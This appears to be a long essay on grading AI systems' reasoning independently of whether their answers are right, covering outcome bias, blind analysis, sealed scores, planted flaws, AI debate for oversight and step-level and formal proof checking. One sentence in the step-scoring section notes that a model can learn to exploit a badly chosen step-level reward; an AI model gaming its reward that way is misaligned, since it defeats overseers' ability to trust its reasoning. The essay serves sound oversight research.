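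If graders differ from the researchers mainly in what they count as an error, clearer instructions should help. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this on an AI judge that read explanations of moral verdicts. When they asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, the judge caught 31% of omissions. When they defined omissions, contradictions and invented details and asked which was present, it caught 79%, and false alarms stayed at 20%. Telling it to look specifically for a missing premise raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. The judge could find most omissions once the instructions defined them, so a low score under general instructions is poor evidence that a model can't detect them.

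This explanation works less well for the open models in the answer-swapping experiment. They were explicitly instructed to fail any solution with gaps or leaps, yet Qwen3-4B caught only 14% of missing steps. Using plainly false explanations is another way to avoid the ambiguity. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which one model answers a question correctly but gives an explanation "wrong enough to truly be incorrect", and an evaluator model must detect the error.

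### Human graders and right or wrong verdicts

No published experiment seems to have shown human graders the same AI rationale with a right answer and with a wrong one. In a study by Wen and colleagues, programmers accepted faulty programs that had passed their tests, but the programs differed along with the test results, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the results.

Park and colleagues came closest to running the missing experiment. They showed each of 800 people a picture and a short description of a situation, along with an AI system's reasoning and verdict on whether something was morally acceptable. The verdict either matched or contradicted the label in a published benchmark, and the reasoning contained either no errors or one planted error. The table shows the share of people who said the reasoning contained an error.

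| Reasoning | Verdict matched the benchmark | Verdict contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Essential step left out | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People were much less likely to report an error when the verdict was right. The difference averaged 24 points across the three kinds of flawed reasoning and was nearly the same, 23 points, on clean reasoning, which had no planted error. So a right verdict seems to have made people less inclined to report an error, without making them any worse at telling flawed reasoning from clean. The study recorded only whether people reported an error, so some who did may have disliked the verdict and never found the planted error.

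Some of this readiness is justified, because someone who is sure a verdict is wrong has reason to think the argument is flawed. Moral verdicts make this harder to assess, because "right" here means only that the verdict agrees with the benchmark's annotators. The reasoning also had to support the verdict, so right and wrong verdicts came with different reasoning. Park and colleagues say their findings do not show that agreeing with a verdict causes people to pay less attention.

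Their experiment also varied the tone of the reasoning, independently of whether the verdict was right. When the wording was hedged, 50% of people reported an error, compared with 41% when it was confident. Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system hardly changed.

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, a separate team, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), did the reverse, keeping the answer the same and changing the rationale. Their 68 participants judged answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The sound rationale places Miami in Florida. The flawed one first places it in California, then puts it on the Atlantic, and correctly concludes that it is not on the West Coast. The flaws made the answers somewhat less credible. People accepted 94% of answers with sound rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones, and average trust in the information fell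 from 4.09 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. The high acceptance rate doesn't show that people were careless, since anyone who knows where Miami is should accept the answer however bad the argument. A sentence expressing certainty or doubt made a larger difference, with people accepting 96% of answers when the rationale sounded sure and 84% when it didn't.

Other studies leave the same comparison open. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) found that people rated explanations more highly when they supported a correct answer, but those explanations differed from the ones for incorrect answers and may have been better. The paper suggests studying bad explanations for correct answers in future research. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) paired accurate AI advice with misleading explanations in logic puzzles and found that the explanations influenced people, which they call an "XAI (explainable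 AI) halo effect". Showing that the accurate advice made the explanations more credible would require also pairing the same explanations with inaccurate advice.

In medicine, *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* reports a case in which flawed reasoning led a model to the correct answer. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, two physicians looked for false logic in 100 of GPT-4's diagnostic rationales without seeing the question, correct answer or grade. The researchers then compared the rationales behind right and wrong answers. This design can show how often right answers rest on bad reasoning, but not whether the physicians would have been more lenient if they had known which answers were right.

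Accepting a bad explanation of a right answer can do harm later. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style, some with no help and others with AI advice that came with correct explanations, incorrect explanations or none. Incorrect explanations for correct advice made people perform worse while using the AI. People also performed worse afterwards, when they classified buildings on their own, because they had learned faulty rules for telling the styles apart.

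## Scoring the reasoning before the result is known

Graders who know that an answer is right find it hard to ignore that when they judge the steps. One remedy is to have them judge the steps before they learn whether the answer is right. Physicists do something similar when they hide their own results from themselves, and some journals review studies before there are any results.

### Hiding the result from the analyst

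In 1932, Frank Dunnington published a measurement of the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The final calculation needed the exact angle between the electron source and the detector. Dunnington had asked a machinist to make this angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and avoided learning the true angle until the rest of the work was finished. Dunnington warned that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value". Klein and Roodman retell the story in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* to explain why many physicists now take similar precautions.

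They think the most common problem is *stopping bias*, in which physicists stop looking for mistakes once the result agrees with what they expected. Suppose the accepted value of some quantity is 50 and the true value is 56. An experiment contains two mistakes, one that lowers the reading by 6 and one that raises it by 4, so it gives 54. The physicists think this is too high, look for the reason, and remove the mistake that adds 4. The result is now 50, which matches the accepted value, so they stop. They have corrected a real mistake, but their result is now 6 below the true value instead of 2.

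Something like this may have happened with the speed of light. Four measurements between 1930 and 1940 agreed with one another but were about 17 kilometres per second too low. Klein and Roodman also examined published measurements of four other quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. They used a standard measure of scatter, which should be about 83 if the measurements differ from the right value only by their stated errors. It was 131 around the averages accepted at the time and 250 around the modern values, so new results tended to lie closer to what physicists already believed. Klein and Roodman call such evidence circumstantial, because experiments that share a technique may also share its undiscovered faults.

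A *blind analysis* hides the result until the researchers have settled their methods. The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued for wider use of the practice in an essay. MacCoun then explained in an interview with Stanford News (2015) that a computer can add random noise to the data, shift the values or scramble the labels, so that researchers don't know whether a decision will help their hypothesis. They can do more analysis after lifting the blind, but they have to report it as "post-blind" and therefore less credible.

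KTeV, an experiment on particles called kaons, measured a small asymmetry between matter and antimatter. Its software reported

displayed value = s × true value + C

where s was either 1 or −1, C was a random number, and the physicists knew neither. With C alone, they could still have seen whether a correction raised or lowered the result. The hidden sign concealed that too. They had to remove it early to estimate some of their errors, but they kept C until a week before they announced the result.

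A team at the University of California, Irvine, used a similar arrangement when it tested Newton's law of gravity in 1985. Someone outside the team withheld the exact value of one of the masses. The physicists wanted to avoid biased choices of data and a "slackening of analysis effort" once their answer began to look right. Their worry about themselves resembles the suspicion that evaluators stop checking once a success has a plausible explanation.

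Blinding can also hide something important. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist whose team was looking for a rare decay. An earlier experiment had suggested that any signal would be tiny, so the team concentrated on reducing background noise. After hearing that another laboratory had found a much larger signal, the physicist looked in a different part of the data and saw it at once, though it had been visible from the first day. Klein and Roodman recommend hiding as little as possible, or letting the team explore part of the data freely.

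They also report that blind analyses have taken longer only to the extent that analysts checked their work more carefully before looking at the result. More careful checking is the effect one would hope for, but this report is the impression of two practitioners, not a measurement. MacCoun argues that researchers should test blind analysis as they would any other treatment.

### Reviewing a study before it has results

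In a *registered report*, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, a journal reviews the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collect data, and agrees to publish the findings whatever they are. The neuroscience journal Cortex was the first to accept such papers, in 2013. A physicist could lift a blind too soon, but these reviewers can't see the result early because it doesn't exist yet. Emerson and colleagues' reviewers, who found about half as many planted errors when a paper had a positive finding, would have had no finding to influence them.

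*An Excess of Positive Results* compares 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The 96% figure would be suspicious even without the comparison. If a typical study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, psychologists who tested only true hypotheses would still fail to find support for about one in five of them.

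Researchers were not randomly assigned to the two formats, so the format itself may not explain the difference in results. People who have a risky idea or want to repeat a doubtful finding gain more from a promise of publication, so registered reports may test hypotheses that are less likely to be true. Even if the format caused the whole difference, the reason might be that journals publish null results they would otherwise have rejected, or that researchers have less freedom to try different analyses until one works. Neither would show that reviewers check more carefully.

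Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) assessed quality more directly by having 353 researchers each review a pair of papers, drawn from 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers. The registered reports did better on the study's 19 criteria, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). The centre promotes the format but states that the study was observational. Careful researchers may be more likely to choose registered reports, and the result also depends on which comparison papers the study used.

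SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of research in psychology, found only limited evidence on registered reports. Randomised trials would help. In *The Registered Revisions Project*, from the Center for Open Science, each participating journal runs one to test a related policy for papers under revision.

### Intentions before outcomes

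Learning the result first can change how people see the methods. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues with 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty. Each participant read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. They learned and reacted to each result before reading the details of the method. Both sides then rated the study that agreed with them more highly, whichever method it had used. One supporter admired how the researchers had selected the states they compared. Another supporter, who had read about the same design with the opposite result, thought the selection was full of flaws. Nobody read the methods first, so the experiment can't show how much that would have helped.

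Across five experiments in *Overcoming the outcome bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), participants judged a person whose fair intentions had led to a bad outcome, a person whose selfish intentions had led to a good one, or both together. Sezer and colleagues expected the side-by-side comparison to reduce outcome bias, but it made the bias worse. People who judged both gave more weight to outcomes when they rewarded and punished the two, and when they considered dealing with them again. The same happened when participants recommended how to divide funds between investment managers. In the final experiment, drawing attention to intentions before revealing the outcomes helped people making the comparison overcome the bias.

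By contrast, Kneer and Skoczeń found that judging two farmers side by side reduced the effect of the outcome on blame. This may be because the farmers had behaved identically, so anyone who saw both could tell that only luck separated them. Sezer and colleagues' pairs differed in intentions as well as outcomes, and outcomes are probably easier to compare. Someone grading two AI rationales that reach different answers faces a similar comparison, and should probably score each one separately.

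Good intentions differ from good reasoning, though, so these results apply to rationales only by analogy. The data are also open to question because one of the paper's four authors, Francesca Gino, has faced accusations of fabricating data in other work, which she denies. Her three co-authors state on Many Co-Authors, a site that records who handled the data in Gino's joint papers, that she was not involved in collecting data for any of the five experiments.

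### Keeping evaluators from looking

*Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) tests what happens when people judge someone before learning the outcome. In the game, one player wins $6 if a die lands on one of that player's winning numbers. The player starts with one number, and a partner can make an effort to help by buying up to four more for 50 cents each. After that, the result depends only on luck. The player always sees how many numbers the partner bought, and can then pay to take away up to $4 of the partner's money.

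Players who saw the roll first took 67 cents less from their partner after a win than after a loss, when the partner had made the same effort. Each extra number the partner bought reduced the punishment by 36 cents among these players, and by 57 cents among players who had to decide before seeing the roll. Hiding the outcome seems to have made punishment depend more on effort, but the evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the effect of luck. The p-value for the difference was 0.08, or 0.13 in an analysis that allowed for similarities between people in the same session.

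Other players could choose whether to see the result early. Nearly 90% looked when it was free, and 30% paid 25 cents to see a result they would soon learn anyway. An evaluator given the same choice will probably look too. In another version, the partner decided whether to show the roll, and showed 85% of wins but 46% of losses. The developer of an AI system would have a similar motive to reveal the system's successes early, so neither the developer nor the grader should control when the grader sees the result.

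Outsiders with no stake in the game were as biased as the players, relative to how strongly each group responded to effort.

An organisation could instead change what it holds people accountable for. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combines nine experiments in which people expected to answer either for their results or for how they had reached them, and finds no reliable difference in performance overall. Accountability for results was associated with better performance on complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and accountability for process with better performance on simple tasks, by about one standard deviation. These estimates are shaky because results varied widely within each group of experiments and only three tasks counted as simple. The paper also seems to contain a copying error, since two unrelated experiments have the same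 group sizes, 207 and 215. The listed sizes add up to 1,362 people, but the paper gives the total as 1,080.

Most of these people were performing a task, such as negotiating a contract. A few experiments asked them to judge job applicants, which is closer to grading. A grader's incentives depend on which result is rewarded. If graders earn a bonus when their scores for the reasoning match the correctness of the answers, they have a reason to guess whether each answer is right and score the reasoning to match. A bonus for finding planted errors avoids this problem, provided that errors are planted in rationales with right answers as well as in those with wrong ones.

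### A sealed score for an AI rationale

A *sealed score* is a rating of the reasoning that a grader records before learning the outcome. Nobody seems to have published a trial of sealed scores for AI rationales, but a procedure could borrow from the practices above. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* explains that blinding in psychology experiments needs at least two parties, one to hide the data and one to plan the analysis. With sealed scores, a coordinator would hold the answers while graders rate the reasoning.

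1. The coordinator removes the final answer from the rationale, along with anything that reveals whether it is right, such as a line reporting that the tests passed.
2. The grader scores the remaining steps from 0 to 10, lists any flaws, and guesses whether the answer is right.
3. The software records the time and locks the score.
4. The coordinator reveals the answer and whether it is correct.
5. The grader may change the score but must give a reason. The log keeps both scores, the reason and the time spent on each reading.

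The last step follows the physicists' rule for post-blind analysis. A grader who finds a real mistake after the result is revealed should be free to correct the score, but others should be able to see when it changed.

The following scores are invented.

| Rationale | Answer | Sealed score | Final score | Revision | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 7 | 8 | +1 | The answer is right |
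| B | Right | 5 | 7 | +2 | Step 3 is valid after all |
| C | Right | 8 | 8 | 0 | None |
| D | Right | 4 | 5 | +1 | The answer is right |
| E | Wrong | 7 | 4 | −3 | Step 2 is false |
| F | Wrong | 6 | 5 | −1 | The answer is wrong |
| G | Wrong | 3 | 3 | 0 | None |
| H | Wrong | 8 | 4 | −4 | Step 5 overlooks a case |

The average revision is (1 + 2 + 0 + 1) / 4 = +1 after a right answer and (−3 − 1 + 0 − 4) / 4 = −2 after a wrong one. With the sealed score as a baseline, which the studies of the bypass operation lacked, we can see that this grader reacted more strongly to failure than to success. A real estimate would need far more than eight rationales.

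Not all of this is bias, because in a problem with a fixed answer, a wrong answer means the argument contains an error, and the grader went back and found it in E and H. If we set to zero the changes for which the grader gave a reason in the steps, the averages are (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = +0.5 after right answers and (0 − 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = −0.25 after wrong ones. A second grader should confirm the reasons first, because people can usually find something to object to once they know an answer is wrong.

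But E and H also suggest uneven checking. The grader missed both flaws the first time and found them after learning that the answers were wrong. Another look at A, C and D might have uncovered flaws too, but the grader had no reason to search because their answers were right. The revisions alone can't show this, so the log should include reading times. The coordinator could also require a second reading of some rationales, chosen at random from those with right and wrong answers, and plant errors in both groups.

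Some scores will change because the grader reads the rationale again. To allow for this, the coordinator can ask for new scores on a few rationales without revealing their answers, and subtract the average change from the change seen when answers are revealed. Graders may also stand by their sealed scores to seem consistent, much as many of Baron and Hershey's students repeated their first ratings. Small revisions therefore don't prove that seeing the answer from the start would have had little influence. Measuring that influence would take a second group of graders who see the answers immediately.

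### Graders who can work out the answer

Deleting "25 miles" from the end of a solution does little good if the line above ends with "40 − 15". Physicists on the BABAR experiment had a similar problem. They could hide the number they were measuring, but they also had to inspect graphs of how long two groups of particles took to decay, and anyone who compared the two curves could see the asymmetry. At first they flipped one curve and shifted both by a hidden amount. Later they found that a single graph combining the two groups was enough for their checks and didn't reveal the result.

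The coordinator could likewise show each grader only some of the steps. In an experiment on the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, two teams each measured one of the quantities needed for the result, and neither team could calculate the result alone. But a grader who sees only half of a rationale can't tell whether a step is missing between the halves.

Graders who can solve the problem themselves can often tell whether the steps are leading to the right answer. Nearly every current AI model can solve primary-school mathematics problems, so hiding the answer from a model may achieve very little. The guesses in the second step help to show how well the blinding worked, but a grader may guess that an answer is wrong because they noticed a flaw in the steps, as a good grader should. The coordinator should therefore ask graders what they based their guesses on.

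The coordinator can give away the answer too. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to add numbers by pawing the ground until it reached the total. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst arranged a test in which nobody present knew both numbers, and Hans could no longer add them. People had been giving the horse cues without realising it. Ideally, whoever talks to the graders shouldn't know which answers are right.

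The coordinator can also show graders an answer instead of hiding it, choosing at random between the original and an altered version. This resembles KTeV's hidden sign, but it is meant to measure the graders' bias. If the same rationales average 7.0 with the right answer and 5.5 with a wrong one, the displayed answer accounts for the 1.5-point difference, apart from chance, because the rest of the text is identical.

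Answer swapping measures bias only where the swap isn't obvious. If a solution reads "22 + 11 = 33, so he watched for 34 hours", the swap has added a real mistake, and the grader is right to take off marks. Some of the changed verdicts in Sun and colleagues' experiment were probably of this kind. Swapping works better when the steps support a conclusion without proving it, as in a diagnosis based on weighing the evidence for two diseases. It works best for forecasts, because the coordinator can change only the reported outcome. A well-argued forecast of a 70% chance of rain is still well argued if the day stays dry. Scores from altered versions measure the graders, so they shouldn't count towards the AI system's record.

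### Combining the sealed score with the result

The final judgment should still take the answer into account, since sound reasoning usually succeeds more often than flawed reasoning. The sealed score can supply the starting probability for the calculation in the first section. Suppose that 60% of past rationales with a sealed score of 6 proved sound, and that the sound ones had right answers 95% of the time and the flawed ones 30% of the time, as in the earlier example. A right answer then raises the chance that the reasoning is sound from 60% to 83%, and a wrong answer lowers it to about 10%.

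The coordinator can do this calculation, so the grader doesn't have to guess how much the answer should matter. The success rates need to come from rationales with the same sealed score. General rates could count the answer twice, because a grader who had worked out the answer might already have factored it into the score.

Some outcomes need monitoring before the graders have finished. Medical researchers used to object that blind analysis might endanger patients in a trial, because the team might not notice that something was going wrong. MacCoun told Stanford News that his solution is a separate monitoring team that can see the results while the analysts remain blind. A hospital that graded an AI system's reasons for recommending drug doses would also need someone to monitor the patients who had already received those doses.

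## Testing the explanation separately from the result

Graders often already know the result, because the patient has gone home or the program has passed its tests, and then a sealed score is no use. They can still test whether the explanation helps people judge if the answer is true, whether its steps are sound, or whether it faithfully describes how the system reached the answer. The right test depends on which of these they want to know. Testing faithfulness means examining the process, as Anthropic's researchers did when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. None of the procedures below does that, so they test only the truth of the answer or the soundness of the steps.

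### Whether explanations help people spot wrong answers

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring *error verifiability*, which is how well an explanation lets a reader tell whether the answer is right. A rater first accepts or rejects each answer without seeing the explanation, and this judgment is used to sort the answers into four groups. A rater then judges the same answers with their explanations. The score, v_bal, is the share of answers judged correctly the second time, averaged across the four groups.

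Suppose a rater judges 100 answers, of which 80 are right.

| Answer | First judgment, without the explanation | Number | Judged correctly with the explanation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |
| Right | Rejected | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 12 | 3 | 0.25 |

v_bal = (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.625

The rater's accuracy rises from 68% to 80%, so the explanations look useful, but the rater now catches seven of the 20 wrong answers instead of eight. A rater who accepted every answer would also be 80% accurate, but would score only (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. A rater who ignored the explanations and repeated every first judgment would also score 0.5.

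A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the explanations helped. A rater who saw no explanations and judged 80% of the answers in each group correctly would score 0.8. The measure is more informative when used to compare different explanations of the same answers.

In the human part of the study, 19 students each judged 16 answers to competition mathematics problems, eight with explanations and eight without. They were right 81% of the time with explanations and 84% without. The difference is about four judgments in 152, so it shows only that explanations didn't greatly help students who could already judge most answers unaided. AI models were the raters in the rest of the study because their judgments agreed moderately well with the students'.

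By this measure, better models did not give more useful explanations. Over the later stages of its training, the open model Tulu3.1-8B became 56 percentage points more accurate on primary-school mathematics, while v_bal barely changed. During one stage, which trained the model on preferences between responses, the share of initially accepted wrong answers that raters caught with the explanation fell from 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made the explanations of wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing. Another possibility is that the model had stopped making the mistakes that were easiest to spot.

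Rewriting the explanations in a simpler, more formal or more structured style did not reliably help, and neither did adding expressions of doubt when the model's confidence was low. Two other methods did help. In *reflect-and-rephrase*, a model compares the explanation with other attempts at the same question, then rewrites it to point out where they disagree. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08 on mathematics but not reliably on factual questions. In *oracle-rephrase*, a stronger model checks each factual claim and marks the doubtful ones, which raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09 on factual questions. In both methods, a model does a check for the evaluator and adds the results to the explanation. Both require extra model runs, and the second also requires a fact-checker with more knowledge than the system under test.

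An evaluator can compute v_bal only for questions with known answers, and only if the system gets enough of them wrong. The score is also the wrong measure for someone who cares about the reasoning, because it falls when a rater recognizes a bad argument for a right answer and therefore rejects the answer.

### Planting flawed rationales

An organisation can test whether graders notice unsound steps by slipping rationales with known flaws into their ordinary work, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. Suppose graders catch 90% of the flaws when the answer is wrong but 70% when it is right. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organisation needs about 60 planted cases in each half. To detect a fall from 90% to 80%, it needs about 200 in each.

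The flaws must be equally hard to spot whether the answer is right or wrong. An evaluator can ensure this by using a bad rule that sometimes works. "It ends in 7, so it is prime" gives the right answer for 37 and the wrong one for 57, which is 3 times 19, but the flaw is the same each time. The evaluator should also include sound explanations with both right and wrong answers, because people in Park and colleagues' experiment reported more errors even in sound reasoning when they saw a wrong verdict.

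A grader should get credit for catching a planted flaw only if they identify it. Graders should also list flaws they would forgive. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier work in which most people who saw a correct AI decision with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two before doubting the decision. A grader who does this may have noticed the flaw and explained it away, and that problem needs a different remedy from failing to notice the flaw.

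#### Flaws that graders seldom meet

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, radiologists have missed as many as 30% of rare targets, and baggage screeners as many as 95%.

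Some of this may be a reasonable response to the odds. If weapons are rare, most suspicious shapes in a suitcase are harmless, so a screener who wants to avoid false alarms should demand stronger evidence. But *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people also check less, looking at fewer objects in each image and deciding sooner that nothing is there.

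These experiments used pictures, and the effect may not carry over to reading arguments. If it does, it matters for AI rationales, because serious flaws behind right answers can be as rare as the 1% in Yeadon and colleagues' physics solutions. It would also make the test harder to run, since planting 120 flaws at a 1% rate would take 12,000 rationales. Planting flaws in one rationale out of ten would cut that to 1,200, but graders who keep finding flaws may look harder than they normally would. Sun and colleagues' human graders may have done this too, since they encountered flaws most of the time.

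More frequent flaws might be useful for that reason. *Individual differences* reports that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and only one worked. That method interrupted the search with bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. But planted cases are not always the best use of effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them into breast screening did not improve detection compared with double screening.

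Nobody seems to have published a test of whether people grading AI rationales can tell which flaws were planted. They might be able to if, say, a different model wrote the flawed versions or a deleted step left an awkward transition. To check, an evaluator can ask graders afterwards to pick out the planted cases and see whether they do better than chance. Telling graders in advance that some flaws are planted is fairer to them and may make them more careful, but the results then show how graders behave when they expect a test.

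Most of the work is in writing and confirming the flaws. At 20 minutes each, 120 flaws would take 40 hours, and the organisation would have to replace any that graders came to recognise. The method does not suit work in which experts disagree about what counts as an error, as the two examiners of the Thai bar exam did. It also does not measure whether graders catch kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

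### Arguments for the opposite answer

Planted flaws measure how well graders catch errors but don't help them judge the next rationale, whereas an argument for the opposite conclusion might. In Slovic and Fischhoff's experiment, explaining the opposite outcome reduced hindsight bias, and a model can supply such an explanation when people don't think of one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when they saw reasons against an answer instead of reasons for it.

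In AI *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only one model, which argues for the wrong answer half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. They each recorded an answer, questioned one or more AI systems over three rounds, then answered again.

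| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate was clearly better than hearing one adviser for people with mainstream views. Sceptics also did better after debate (69.0% compared with 64.3%), but that gap could be due to chance.

The single adviser did badly largely because it was wrong so often. The paper's figures imply that judges ended up right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the right answer and 37% of the time when it didn't. If judges reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would be more accurate than with debate once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. But debate gives better protection against the errors that remain. In 140 sessions, the adviser argued against a judge who had started with the right answer, and the judge abandoned that answer in half of them.

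Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, with 507 people in five set-ups. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments, one for a true statement and the other for a false one. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but stayed about the same with a single adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

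This improvement may be partly due to chance. The judges of debates had started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of them could have improved just by guessing again. Afterwards, they were about nine percentage points more accurate than the people who had heard one adviser. But judging by the percentages, there were only about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, and chance could easily produce such a gap between groups that small.

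In another set-up, people discussed the debate in small groups after reading it. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When the researchers pooled people's separate answers and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

#### Where debate has failed

Debate did not help human judges in two earlier experiments by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022). In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, judges who had not read the full text saw one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well with the arguments as without them.

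Later experiments had better results when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) suggests a possible reason. In one of those experiments, many of the judges' errors with a single adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent with the same text can quote what the adviser left out. If neither debater has anything to reveal, the judge may have two plausible arguments and no better way to choose between them.

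Results are also mixed when AI models act as judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let the two advisers change their minds and look for the exact point where they disagreed. Model judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. But when the advisers agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so the judge's own checking hardly affects accuracy, which then depends on the advisers. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest.

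All these experiments test whether the answer is true. When everyone already knows that the answer is right, arguing for another one is pointless. A second model could instead attack the reasoning, for example by arguing that the third step doesn't follow, while the first defends it, but none of the debate experiments above tried this. Such a test should include sound rationales, because a persuasive critic may also persuade people to reject good reasoning, much as the arguments in Palta and colleagues' study made people doubt right answers. The sessions may also need to be shorter for routine answers, since Rahman and colleagues' took about 11 minutes each.

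### Scoring each step

A debate about one step takes a judge's attention away from the others, whereas step-by-step feedback covers them all. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) traces the early development of such feedback in mathematics to work by Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a reward for the right final answer is easy to provide but doesn't identify the step that caused a success or a failure. Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a collection of step-level feedback, and showed that such feedback can improve a model's reasoning. However, step-level feedback takes more effort to collect, and a model can learn to exploit it if the scoring rule is badly chosen.

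Developers have since automated much of the labelling and had models write out their reasons before scoring a step. One newer training method for code, also described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models*, gives credit for good reasoning only when the program is correct, so a model can't earn the reward with an elegant argument for a broken program. But the method still depends on a judge that can recognise bad reasoning behind working code, and models that score steps often miss flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer.

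Researchers now also have models check whole proofs one step at a time. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 difficult proofs, ten of them invalid. A model that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten but missed two that presented false mathematical facts in a rigorous-looking format. An AI agent that checked each step separately, and traced the outside facts each one relied on, rejected all ten. That is only two more proofs, from a set the researchers had picked to be challenging. The agent also made mistakes because it lacked knowledge of certain conventions in specialised fields, where mathematicians leave some properties of objects unstated.

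Checking many steps also gives a checker many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in 45% of sound 30-step solutions. Somebody then has to examine those flags or accept losing good solutions. A stricter checker catches more flaws but also raises more false alarms.

Step scoring tests soundness, so it is useful even when the answer is known. It works best where logic alone decides whether a step is valid. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that a system that retrieves passages needs a further check, because a step can be logical and still lack support in those passages. A doctor's rationale has the same problem when it cites a test result. Since a missing step has no score, the checker has to ask whether each step follows from the ones before it, as well as whether it is true.

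### Proving the result by computer

In mathematics, a computer can test the explanation without a grader's judgment. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and Mathlib is its main library of mathematics.

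On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, and it came as 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
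2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

This settles the theorem, and it is a better check than any reader could make because the result doesn't depend on anyone's confidence in Alpöge, Claude or the argument.

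Running the checks takes fairly little time for a theorem of this importance. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker took 28 minutes. Ordinary computers may not be enough, though. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard describes running out of memory while compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeding only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

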